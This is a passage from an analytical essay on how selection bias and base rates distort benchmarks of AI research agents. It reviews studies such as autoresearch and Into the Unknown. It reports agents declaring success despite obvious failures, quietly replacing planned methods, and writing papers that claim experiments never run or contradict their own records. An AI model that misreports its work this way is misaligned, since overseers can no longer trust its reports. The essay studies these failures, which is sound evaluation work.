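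Si and colleagues first ran 50 ideas each from Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and most of the ideas led to a working experiment. Sonnet completed 84% of its own ideas on post-training and 90% on pre-training. When GPT-5 wrote the code for Sonnet's ideas, those figures fell to 42% and 78%. A low count of successes may therefore reflect the coding more than the ideas.

The best of the 50 beat the baseline on both problems. Sonnet's best idea reached 60.4% on post-training, and Opus's best lowered the pre-training loss to 3.237.

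Each model then searched for ten rounds, proposing 500 ideas on post-training and 800 on pre-training. The table covers only the ideas that needed new code rather than a change of settings.

| Model | Average accuracy (baseline 48.0%) | Best accuracy | Average loss (baseline 3.255) | Best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.5% | 60.0% | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 67.4% | 3.679 | 3.208 |
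| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.5% | 61.6% | 3.419 | 3.141 |

In every case the average idea was worse than the baseline, although the best idea beat it. Ideas that only changed settings were safer. Sonnet's ideas of this kind averaged 48.4% and 3.251, slightly better than the baselines, and one of them reached 69.4%, the highest accuracy in the search.

These averages don't show what share of ideas beat the baseline, because one bad failure can outweigh many small gains. If 80% of ideas had a loss of 3.24, slightly better than the baseline, and the other 20% had a loss of 6.5, the average would be 3.89, about the same as GPT-5's. Si and colleagues have released the records of individual runs, so anyone could count the share.

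Another of their experiments does limit how many ideas could have beaten the baseline. They used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas, and scored any idea that failed to run as zero. At the start, the model's post-training ideas, proposed in batches of 256, had an average accuracy of 25.3%. The baseline's accuracy was 48%, so no more than 53% of the ideas can have beaten it. A larger share would have raised the average above 25.3% even if every other idea had scored zero. For pre-training, where the score was one divided by the loss, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 63%. The true shares are probably well below these limits, since ideas that ran but did worse than the baseline also added to the average.

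### What the best of 50 hides

If only 5% of a model's ideas beat the baseline, the chance that at least one of 50 does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If half of its ideas beat the baseline, the chance is practically 100%. A reader who learns only that the best of 50 ideas won can therefore hardly tell whether the model's success rate is 5% or 50%.

The winning margin can also be misleading. If none of the 50 ideas had any effect and their scores differed only by random noise, the best would still score about 2.2 standard deviations above the average. Sonnet's gain of 12 points looks too large to be luck. Opus's reduction of 0.018 in the loss is harder to judge without knowing how much the baseline varies from run to run.

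Si and colleagues also tested their best pre-training idea under the rules of the NanoGPT speedrun. It reached the target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the baseline and 2.1 for the best human entry. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether the winning ideas work on larger models or other data.

Examples can mislead in the same way as best scores. In a table of seven post-training ideas that ran successfully, six beat the baseline. A reader who remembered only those seven would think most ideas work, but the average idea in the search did worse than the baseline.

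It is reasonable to report the best result, as long as the report also gives the share of ideas that succeeded. Si and colleagues argue that discovery depends on the best ideas, since one breakthrough is worth more than many safe ideas. A lab that can afford 50 experiments will care most about the best result, but it needs the share to decide how many experiments to pay for. At 2%, it should expect one success in 50 ideas, and at 20%, one in five.

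The reinforcement learning experiment also shows how the average can improve without better discoveries. Training raised average accuracy on the post-training task from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best score didn't steadily improve. On the pre-training task, versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch and 119 of 128 by the end. If changes like these work, a tally of successes would make the trained model look like a better judge of research directions, even though it had mostly stopped exploring.

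### When people carry out the ideas

An earlier study removes much of the doubt about coding, because experienced researchers ran the experiments. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 people and randomly assigned each an idea for a new way of prompting language models. Human researchers had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet the other 24. Participants didn't know which kind they had. They could adjust details such as the datasets but not the method, and they spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the results. Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ones similar reviewers had given the ideas alone.

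Before anyone ran the experiments, reviewers rated the AI ideas higher than the human ideas. On effectiveness, the AI ideas averaged 6.0 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.8. After the experiments, the AI average fell to 4.1 and the human average stayed at 4.8. Scores for the AI ideas also fell further on novelty, excitement and overall quality. The human ideas then had higher averages on all four measures, but these differences were not statistically significant when each project counted once.

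One reason is that people judging an untested idea tend to assume it will work. One reviewer wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that there might be no paper if they failed. A score given on that assumption reflects how valuable success would be, but not how likely it is. Execution also exposed missing baselines, high computing costs and poor experimental design. In six of the AI projects, participants replaced human evaluation with automatic evaluation, which may have weakened those projects. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the scores of AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of human ideas.

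The effectiveness scores can't be turned into a success rate. An average of 4.1 suggests that many of the AI ideas brought little or no improvement, but a reviewer might give a low score to a real gain over a weak baseline. The main results don't include a count of the ideas that beat their baselines.

Even a complete count of the 43 finished projects would leave some uncertainty, because 66 people signed up. Si and colleagues report that one project ended because the idea was too vague and that the other participants who left did so for personal reasons. Some may have found it easier to leave when their early results were discouraging. Suppose 20 of the 43 finished projects (47%) had beaten their baselines. The share for all 66 could then be anywhere from 30% to 65%, depending on how the other 23 would have turned out.

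Several participants later turned their projects into paper submissions, and Si and colleagues cite three of these. A benchmark builder who searched the literature might find those papers but would miss most of the other projects.

### One success in four, or none

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to have a group of agents turn machine learning ideas into finished papers. The agents generated the ideas by combining pairs of papers from a set of more than 135 published ones. Trehan and Chopra narrowed these ideas to four with the help of automated reviews and asked the source papers' authors about quality and feasibility. Three of the four attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by Agents4Science, a conference that requires AI systems as first authors. The conference also accepted 47 of the other 253 valid submissions.

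That is a success rate of 25% if success means an accepted paper. The fourth idea was to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, by measuring how much the meaning of the model's answers varies. The paper explains why this kind of detection fails. Reviewers valued it as a negative result, though one regretted that it offered no alternative method. If success means a method that works, none of the four ideas succeeded.

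The three failures don't show that the ideas were unsound. In one, the coding agent ran into time limits after 1% of the training steps and replaced the planned method with a simpler one. In another, the plan was to train on a fixed set of recorded data, but the baseline it built on has to gather new data as it learns. Trehan and Chopra also describe agents going ahead with a comparison when the baseline was performing 95% below its published level, so the result could not show whether the idea was sound.

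Four attempts would be too few to estimate a success rate, even if the failures were clear-cut. One success in four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%, and people had chosen these four from a much larger pool.

A project that counted successes from its agents' own reports would include false ones in its record. Trehan and Chopra say that agents repeatedly declared success despite obvious failures, in part because they evaluated summary files written by other agents and ignored the raw logs. In the one attempt that led to a paper, some degenerate output went unnoticed until a person stepped in.

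### Ideas that people have already screened

Counts of methods or discoveries are available for two other systems, but in both cases people had first removed some of the ideas. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes a system that proposes ideas and tests them by writing and running code. Its developers picked 50 ideas that seemed possible to implement, differed from one another and had no obvious flaws in method. These led to six discoveries that experts judged valid, or 12% of the ideas. The developers call the discoveries incremental and say that, because they screened the ideas, they cannot estimate what share of all the system's ideas would succeed.

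*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that starts from one published paper and tries to improve on its method. The developers wanted one successful idea per paper and generated about ten to get it. Human reviewers rejected some, and others failed to beat the baseline when tested. The success rate is about 10% if the rejected ideas count as failures. This rate also depends on when the developers stopped looking, since they were aiming for a single success.

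The same report says that DeepScientist, a much larger project, found genuine innovations in only a tiny share of the ideas it generated. That share can't be compared with the rates above, because the summary is second-hand and some of the ideas may not have been tested.

### Hundreds of changes to one program

The longest run of trials comes from autoresearch, a program Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An agent edits a single training script, trains a small language model for a fixed time, usually five minutes, and checks the validation loss. The agent keeps the change if the loss has fallen, and otherwise restores the previous version and tries something else.

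In *The Karpathy Loop*, Kahn (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a rate of about 3%. VentureBeat gives the same approximate numbers. Both are press accounts of what Karpathy posted on X, so their counts aren't independent. The 20 changes cut training time by 11% when applied together to a larger model.

A run like this will keep some changes that do nothing. Suppose none of the 700 changes had any effect and the loss varied only by chance. The first change would have a 1/2 chance of beating the baseline, the second a 1/3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of kept changes would be 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701, or about six. Some of Karpathy's 20 may therefore be luck, but subtracting six would not give the number of real improvements, because real improvements make the best score harder to beat by luck and harmful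 changes are less likely to beat it.

A user on the project's discussion page raised a related concern that so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set, because the agent might adapt the script to quirks of the text used for scoring. The larger model trained faster with the changes, which is fairly good evidence that the 20 changes as a group did more than fit those quirks, though it doesn't show which of them were responsible.

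The website The New Guard ran the same program on a smaller graphics card and kept seven of the first 33 changes, or 21%. By the calculation above, luck alone would produce about three. The higher rate may also reflect an easier starting point. Karpathy believed his project was already well tuned, whereas The New Guard had just resized the model to suit its hardware, and the changes it kept were mostly simple ones, such as adjusting learning rates. Base rates usually fall as a program improves, because the easy improvements are found first.

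Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, a set of older techniques for automatically choosing a model's design and settings. He replied that those techniques were far weaker, since his agent can write any code and learn from its earlier experiments. If the critics are right and most of the agent's changes are tuning, the 3% rate covers changes much smaller than the methods and findings used as targets in rediscovery tests.

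### Why the rates can't be averaged

The table collects these records. The first two rows give ceilings from the start of the reinforcement learning experiment, before training changed the model's ideas.

| Record | Who chose the directions | What counted as success | Tried | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues (2026), post-training | Qwen3-30B | Accuracy above 48.0% | 256 per batch | At most 53% |
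| Si and colleagues (2026), pre-training | Qwen3-30B | Loss below 3.255 | 128 per batch | At most about 63% |
| Si and colleagues (2025) | Human researchers (19 ideas) and an agent (24 ideas) | No pass mark, only reviewers' scores | 43 | No count |
| Trehan and Chopra | Agents, then people | An accepted paper | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| Trehan and Chopra | Agents, then people | A method that works | 4 | 0 |
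| *CodeScientist* | The system, then people | A discovery that experts validated | 50 | 6 (12%) |
| *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* | The system, then people | Beating the source paper's method | About 10 per paper | 1 per paper (about 10%) |
| Autoresearch, as Kahn reports it | An agent | A change that improved training | About 700 | About 20 (3%) |
| Autoresearch, The New Guard | An agent | A change that lowered the loss | 33 | 7 (21%) |

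An average of these success rates would mean very little, because it depends heavily on how it is calculated. Five records have a success rate above zero, counting Trehan and Chopra once and Jr. AI Scientist's ten ideas as a single set. Pooling their attempts gives 35 successes in 797, or 4%, because most of the attempts come from Karpathy's run. Averaging the five percentages gives 14%.

The bigger problem is that the attempts are different sizes. A change to a learning rate takes five minutes to test, while a prompting method took a researcher about 100 hours. If each small change independently has a 3% chance of working, an agent that tries 50 of them has a 78% chance of finding at least one that works. Karpathy's two-day run, counted as a single project, is one success in one attempt. A rediscovery task usually covers a whole method or finding, so the records of methods and discoveries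 are the closest match, but they are also among the smallest.

The records allow a rough estimate of how far a rediscovery score might exceed an agent's yield. None of these projects measured s for its agents, so it has to be assumed. If s is 50%, yields from 25% down to 3% give scores 2 to 17 times the yield, and if s is 100%, the scores are 4 to 35 times the yield. The high end comes from small changes to a program and the low end from a single accepted paper, so the range of 2 to 35 reflects the choice of unit as much as it reflects AI research.

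For whole methods and discoveries, with yields of 10% to 12%, the score would be about 4 to 10 times the yield. The true ratio could be higher because some of the recorded wins may be luck, and because people had already thrown out weak ideas before or during the count, so an agent working alone would probably have a lower yield. Better agents could lower the ratio by proposing better ideas, but not by coding better.

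## Research questions set before the answer was known

Two projects from 2026 gave agents research questions that had no published answer. One took its questions from finished papers that were still private, and the other asked scientists for promising ideas that nobody had published. People still chose the questions in both projects, which can favor directions that work.

### Two private papers

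Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public. An agent worked on each question and wrote a paper, which an author of the original then reviewed as a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

One question was whether a language model's persona, meaning its stable patterns of behavior, can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model making predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. The detector has to work on new data without the right answers.

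Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for model use, further credit for GPUs and open access to the web. The original deadline was five days, but Kirgis and colleagues added a sixth day after both agents handed in drafts that their own automated reviews had rated too low for acceptance.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing broken GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments, except for one software bug that people had to patch. But they dropped ideas quickly. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It aimed to show that trained traits would carry over to behavior it hadn't trained, but gave up that claim when an early test found no effect. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining 100 or more hours on its negative-result paper. Both agents used less than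 half of their model budget.

David Africa reviewed the persona paper and gave it 2 out of 6. Africa objected that the agent had hand-picked its traits, trained on small datasets and measured each trait mainly by counting words associated with it, which could exaggerate the effect of the training. Viet Nguyen gave the detector paper 1 out of 6 and said that ruling out every signal from inside the model after a few had failed was "a huge leap". The paper also proposed a detector that ignores the model's internals, but Nguyen judged that it repeated earlier work. The detector's score fell from 0.76 on artificial changes in the data to 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

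The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Both papers were far enough below the bar that these biases probably didn't decide the outcome.

To check whether the agent software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's own software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But its experiments were again too small, and it also ended with a negative result. The agreement between the two agents is weak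 evidence that the question is a dead end, because the original authors had a result they thought worth submitting.

### What secrecy leaves in place

Using private papers prevents contamination but does much less to reduce selection bias. Both projects had lasted months and produced a paper that its authors considered ready for NeurIPS. If either had failed in its second month, it would have produced no submission to use. Kirgis and colleagues also deliberately chose high-quality papers.

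Working from submissions does avoid the later filters of peer review and attention, but most negative results probably disappear before that stage.

The original research questions were meant to avoid hinting at promising methods, but the wording of the detector question still reveals the expected result. The agent must design a detector and explain why this type of model makes the approach possible. The question also describes a detector that doesn't use the model's special features as "leaving signal on the table". An agent that found no useful signal would have to contradict its instructions. The persona question is more neutral. It requires a method for shifting behavior, but it also requires evidence about whether the traits are independent, which could go either way.

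The agents did reach some real dead ends. Both reviewers said the agents' early ideas resembled their own, and Nguyen wrote that "indeed these signals don't work" about the signals the detector agent had rejected. So the agent was right about the signals it tested, but it had no basis for its general conclusion. FIRE-Bench would credit such a result only if the source paper reported it. Nguyen's review also gave it little credit, partly because Kirgis and colleagues asked for a grade by conference standards. This kind of grading can reintroduce any preference reviewers have for positive results, though the agent's overstated conclusion was enough to justify a low mark.

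Africa was more interested in a negative finding from the persona agent. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent trained models only on the style of such answers and saw no wider misbehavior. Africa considered this significant because it was unexpected, but also suspected that small datasets explained much of the agent's failure to produce harmful behavior, which would mean the result came from a weak experiment.

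### Fifteen directions with no known outcome

Research projects didn't need to have been completed to be included in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. As far as each scientist knew, the follow-up was unpublished and would deserve publication if done well. The subjects include quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry and materials science, so only some of the follow-ups are machine learning research.

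The scientists also described what a successful paper would have to contain. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into task descriptions and grading rubrics, to which the scientists made 112 edits. Each agent received the task description along with the original paper, its code and its data. It had no time limit, and the evaluators restarted it for up to five rounds if its work was unfinished. A submission had to meet three conditions:

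- Integrity: the paper makes no false or untraceable claims about the work.
- Completeness: the paper, code and records include everything the task requires.
- Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

Nine agents wrote 135 papers, none of which met the sufficiency condition. Only one met the other two, integrity and completeness. In total, 114 papers failed on integrity, but the failure rate varied widely between agents. The table's last column covers the rubric items for completeness and sufficiency.

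| Model | Papers that passed integrity, out of 15 | Papers claiming work that was never done, out of 15 | Other rubric items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 4 | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 9 | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 11 | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 60.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 12 | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 9 | 51.8% |
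| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 44.3% |

A submission fails the integrity check if it fails a single item. The most common fault was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which graders found in 90 submissions. Reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records in 85 submissions. Lowering the pass mark to 90% of the items raises Astra to 13 papers and Sol and Opus 5.5 to nine each. The other six agents stay at zero, so stray errors don't explain their results.

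Astra's lead should be treated with some caution because Astra also graded every submission, including its own. The scientists reviewed a sample of papers without knowing which agent had written them, and the automated grades matched all 41 of their judgments about whether a paper had achieved its goal. But that sample included only papers by Opus 5, Fable 5 and Sol, so it can't show whether Astra grades its own papers fairly.

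Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check in *Into the Unknown* on all 15 papers, yet Kirgis and colleagues found no significant dishonesty in their runs with the same model. They looked for agents that hid or misrepresented work to support a more attractive conclusion, whereas *Into the Unknown* also penalizes careless inconsistencies. They also told the main agent to check its helpers' work, and it caught five false reports before they reached the final paper. It's hard to say how much each difference matters because Kirgis and colleagues had only two main runs.

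Neither project measures the false success rate f. An agent that claims an experiment it never ran may not claim that the direction worked, and the direction may in fact be viable. But 68 of 135 papers claim work that was never done, which is a good reason to distrust any success that most of these agents report.

### Expert hope as a filter

A scientist had to believe in each of the 15 directions, but no one had to show that it worked before it was included. The base rate of success is therefore probably lower than for the two NeurIPS questions, though nobody knows by how much. But the scientists understand their own methods well, and each idea extends research that had already succeeded. Eight of the original papers date from 2024 or earlier, and the builders chose these partly for their high citation counts. These facts should all raise the chance that a follow-up works.

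Requiring the follow-up to be unpublished could leave a collection with more dead ends than the experts expect. One direction extends a 2018 chemistry paper with 428 citations. If nobody has published the follow-up after eight years, other groups may have tried it and shelved the results. The scientists may also have kept their best ideas for themselves. Both explanations are speculative.

### When a negative answer can pass

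About half of the directions are exploratory, meaning the agent has to test a hypothesis or find where a method fails. The scientists' edits show that a well-supported "no" is a valid answer for some of these tasks but not others.

It can pass in a study of color vision. People see a large difference between two colors as smaller than the sum of the small steps between them, and the agent has to test whether the eye's cone cells explain this effect. The task description allows for either answer and requires the agent to compare the cone explanation with the best of five alternatives.

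Other exploratory tasks require a particular kind of finding. In one, the agent has to map where a theory about crossing laser beams stops matching simulations. The rubric requires specific boundaries with statistical support, so an agent that found the theory accurate everywhere it looked would probably fail. In another, the agent has to test whether adding certain interactions to a quantum model reproduces the behavior of plasma. The success conditions require the model to agree with a separate classical calculation at four or more points, so even a careful demonstration that the two disagree would not meet them.

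Some tasks that call for a better method offer partial credit. In one task, on models of the forces between atoms, full success means cutting the number of computationally demanding training calculations at least fivefold. A twofold or threefold cut earns some credit, particularly if the agent shows why a larger one is impossible. That is a sensible way to reward a partly negative answer. But the main results of *Into the Unknown* count a rubric item as passed only if it gets the highest rating, so partial credit doesn't help a paper meet the three conditions.

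### Reading a zero

Failures of integrity and completeness are the agent's fault whether or not the direction is viable, because an agent can always report a dead end honestly and supply the required files. Failures of sufficiency are harder to interpret, because many of the sufficiency requirements can be met only if the direction works.

No paper passed for sufficiency also partly because each had to pass every sufficiency item. The graders found that 83 of the 135 papers missed the scientific targets. The other 52 failed for different reasons, such as departing from the required method or explaining the results poorly. If a rubric had 30 independent items, an agent that passed each one 84% of the time would pass all 30 about once in 200 attempts. When the evaluators required only 90% of the sufficiency items, 12 papers passed.

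Even with a fair pass mark, a score of zero could result from a weak agent or from a lack of viable directions. The hypothetical agent from earlier succeeds on half of viable directions (s = 0.5), but only a tenth of directions are viable (π = 0.1), so its yield is 5%. A much weaker agent that succeeds on only 5% of viable directions would have the same yield if every direction were viable. Each agent has a 46% chance of no successes in 15 independent attempts. Testing nine agents doesn't settle which explanation is right, because all nine worked on the same 15 directions.

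In one of Sol's runs, the agent had to replace a hand-designed description of atoms' surroundings with a learned one that needed less training data. Its method beat the baseline in one test and lost in another. After substantial attempts at improvement, the method still missed the target for data efficiency and did worse than the baseline on all three additional materials. The agent acknowledged this and wrote the paper. *Into the Unknown* presents the run as an example of insufficient backtracking, on the grounds that the agent should have improved its method or started again. That criticism is fair if some learned description can meet the target, but nobody has yet shown whether one can, and if none can, the agent was right to stop.

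Having a skilled human team try the same 15 directions would help separate the explanations for the agents' zero successes. If the team met the conditions on 12, most of the agents' failures would be due to the agents themselves. If the team worked carefully and failed on 12, those directions might be null targets, and the agents' failures on them would be little evidence of their ability.

People had already attempted the two NeurIPS questions, so it is easier to attribute failures on them to the agents. But Kirgis and colleagues could use these questions only because the human attempts had produced papers, so the choice of questions depended on the same evidence that makes the failures interpretable.

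### Why these results don't give an inflation factor

The two designs have almost opposite strengths.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | *Into the Unknown* |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining selection | Researchers had a result worth submitting | Experts expected a publishable result |
| Sample | 2 questions, 3 full runs | 15 directions, 135 papers |
| Grading | An author of the original paper | A language model using rubrics that experts edited |
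| Cost | About $1,300 to at least $3,000 per run, plus days of expert review | An average of 14 hours of agent time and 28 minutes of grading per paper, plus experts' time to write and edit the tasks |

An author who has spent months on a question can spot a weak argument that would satisfy a rubric. In *Into the Unknown*, scientists commented on papers' scientific quality and impact, and the automated grades agreed with only about two-thirds of the comments that the rubrics covered. The rubrics are more useful for comparing agents, because they apply the same requirements to all nine agents. Kirgis and colleagues' two questions are too few for such a comparison.

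Comparing these results with rediscovery scores doesn't reliably show how much selection inflates those scores, because the answer depends on the measure used. The best agent on FIRE-Bench, which gives partial credit, scored 46.7, while no agent in *Into the Unknown* produced a valid paper, so the ratio would be infinite. But Astra passed 83.6% of the rubric items for completeness and sufficiency, and by that measure agents appear to do better on open questions than on published ones.

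Both comparisons are meaningless because the agents, tasks and standards differ. FIRE-Bench measures how well agents from mid-2025 recover findings about language models, while *Into the Unknown* measures how fully agents from 2026 meet a scientist's requirements, mostly in the natural sciences. The two rejections from NeurIPS authors were based on a third standard. Isolating the effect of selection would require the same agents to attempt proven and unproven research directions of similar difficulty under the same pass mark, which neither project tried to do.

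## Ways to correct for the missing failures

Without a direct comparison of proven and unproven directions, researchers can either adjust the scores they already have or add failures to the tests. Adjusting scores takes less work but requires facts about unpublished research that machine learning researchers have mostly not collected.

### Multiplying by an outside base rate

The simplest correction estimates an agent's yield by multiplying its success rate on proven targets (s) by a base rate of viable directions (π) from another source. An agent with s = 0.4 has a yield of 2% if 5% of directions are viable and 8% if 20% are. If π is 44%, the share of psychology's registered reports that supported their first hypothesis, the yield is 17.6%. The same agent's yield therefore varies almost ninefold across these base rates.

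A better estimate of s would hardly narrow that range. If s = 0.4 were estimated from 100 independent targets, its 95% interval would be about 0.3 to 0.5, which changes each yield by only a quarter.

Most records of complete attempts can't supply π because they give the yield, which already reflects failures of execution. Multiplying CodeScientist's 12% by 0.4, for example, would count those failures twice. Recovering π would require dividing the 12% by CodeScientist's own s, which nobody has measured.

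An F1 score like the one Wang and colleagues report can't substitute for s either, because it gives partial credit. Suppose one agent scores 40 on every task and another scores 100 on two-fifths of the tasks and zero on the rest. Both average 40. If success means a score of at least 80, s is zero for the first agent and 0.4 for the second. With π at 20%, their yields would be zero and 8%.

### Weighting results by their chance of publication

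A second approach is to estimate the full set of attempts from the published ones. If a type of result has a probability p of being published, each published example stands for 1/p attempts. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting.

Suppose a literature contains 90 successes and 10 failures, and that successes have a 0.9 chance of publication and failures a 0.1 chance. The 90 successes imply 100 attempts that succeeded, and the 10 failures imply 100 that failed. The base rate is then 50%, although 90% of the published results are successes. (This treats every success as real and every failure as a dead end.)

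The estimate depends heavily on the probability that a failure is published. If that probability is 0.05, the same literature implies 200 failures and a base rate of 33%. If it is 0.2, the literature implies 50 failures and a base rate of 67%. The estimate is also subject to chance because it is based on only ten published failures. Even if the probability were exactly 0.1, the 95% interval for the number of failed attempts would run from about 48 to 184.

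Dahl applies this reasoning to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026). Chen and colleagues took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, and used a language model to identify four to eight earlier works behind each one. They then gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine models and asked for a new idea. A need to connect separate lines of work motivated 12.1% of the human ideas, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models have a narrower range than human researchers.

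Dahl objects that people may have just as many ideas of this kind but reject the weak ones before publication, in which case each published idea should have a large weight. He illustrates this with an invented distribution and says that the survival probabilities needed for a real estimate are unobserved.

The filter would have to be strong to explain the whole gap. For human first ideas to match the models', ideas that connect fields would have to survive between 6.5 and 13 times less often than other ideas. Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate every idea for how specific and how generic it was, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than the human papers on both. This counts a little against Dahl's suggestion that ideas that connect fields are mostly weak, though the ratings cover all of the model's ideas and come from another model. Survivorship probably explains part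 of the gap, but nobody can say how much.

Medicine has better data for this method because researchers register clinical trials before starting them. A registry therefore lists trials that were never published, usually with their planned number of patients. *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting* (Huang, Morikawa and colleagues, 2021) uses registries to estimate the weights. *Publication bias adjustment in network meta-analysis* (2024) applies the approach to comparisons of several treatments, assuming that unpublished trials reached their planned size.

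Machine learning has no such registry. Researchers could use ICLR's public record of rejected submissions to estimate how much less often reviewers accept negative results, but much of the loss happens before submission. Chauhan cites Franco and colleagues' study of social science experiments, in which strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than null results to be written up.

Weighting cannot recover work that had no chance of publication. Suppose that, besides the 200 attempts in the example, there were 300 more that people abandoned after a week and would never have written up. The true base rate would be 20%, but the published papers would be the same, so the method would still give 50%.

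### Estimating the filter from published numbers

Selection models estimate the publication filter from the pattern of published results, without a list of unpublished studies. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019) gives two ways of doing this.

One way is to use replications to estimate how much publication favors significant results. Suppose teams repeat a set of published experiments with the same methods and sample sizes. If significance didn't affect which originals were published, a significant original followed by an insignificant replication should be as common as the reverse, because the two experiments are interchangeable. If there are 40 pairs of the first kind and four of the second, significant results were ten times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

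The other way uses only published estimates and their standard errors. Small studies give noisier estimates than large ones, but otherwise the two sets of results should look alike. If small studies report hardly any effects near zero while large studies report many, small studies with such results were probably filtered out. This assumes that a study's precision is unrelated to the size of the true effect.

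Using replications, Andrews and Kasy estimate that significant results in experimental economics and psychology were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones. In research on minimum wages, studies finding a significant loss of jobs were about three times more likely to be published. For studies of deworming and children's weight, the estimate suggested that insignificant results were more likely to be published, but it was too uncertain to rule out the possibility that there was no publication bias.

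These methods can estimate only relative probabilities of publication, because halving every study's chance of publication would not change the mix of published results. Relative probabilities are still enough to estimate the share of completed studies that were positive. If 96% of a psychology literature is positive and positive results are 30 times as likely to be published, about 44% of the completed studies were positive. This matches the figure from registered reports, which is encouraging, but the two estimates come from different samples and define a positive result differently, so some of the agreement is luck.

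With further assumptions, a selection model can also estimate the distribution of true effects across all completed studies, published or not. The share of effects above a chosen threshold would then approximate π. The estimate would still omit projects that people dropped before they had a result.

Machine learning papers rarely supply the inputs a selection model needs. Many report a single score with no measure of uncertainty, and the error bars in other papers can mean different things. *ARA* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist with instructions to state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and whether it reflects the split of the data, the random starting point of training or something else. Suppose a paper reports a gain of one point, plus or minus 0.5, over five runs. The gain is 2 standard errors if the 0.5 is a standard error and 4.5 if it is a standard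 deviation. These would be very different inputs to a selection model.

Weak baselines also violate the models' assumption that estimates are unbiased before they are selected for publication. A researcher who tunes only the new method biases the comparison in its favor.

Software for these corrections already exists. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) lists several packages, including one by Kranz and Kasy for the method that uses standard errors. Test builders would still need suitable data, which they could create by rerunning their source experiments and recording the original and new results with their uncertainty. The builders of ResearchGym did something similar for five papers when they confirmed that the published methods worked. A useful sample would need perhaps a few hundred papers, including some with null results.

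### What null targets can establish

Null targets can be used to measure the false success rate f, which none of these adjustments measures. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that this rate is the quantity to measure for AI-generated science in general, because a convincing result is evidence only if it would rarely appear when the effect is absent.

A perfect record on a few null targets still leaves considerable doubt. If an agent makes no false claims on n independent null targets, then with 95% confidence f is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n. The table shows the smallest share of claims that are true consistent with each result, for an agent with s = 0.4 and targets with π = 0.1.

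| Null targets | False claims | Highest plausible f | Lowest share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 15% | 23% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% | 31% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% | 60% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 82% |

Ten runs on each of 30 targets would not count as 300 independent trials, because an agent that avoids a false claim once will probably avoid it again on the same target. A null-target test also needs to fix the number of runs in advance and count every run that starts, including incomplete ones, or an evaluator could discard an unfavorable run as a crash. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to its audits, which use the same formula to check whether an agent could have reached its result without its experiments.

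The test must also cover the whole procedure people will use, including selecting the best run. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's running example, reporting the best of 20 independent attempts raises the rate of convincing false results from 2% to 33%. A lab that tests single runs on null targets but reports the best of 20 in practice would badly underestimate f.

There is some reason to expect high values of f. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of ten models running in Claude Code, in which 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) still ended with a message that the work was complete. Those runs failed on ordinary tasks, so the figure isn't an estimate of f.

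### Null targets made from noise

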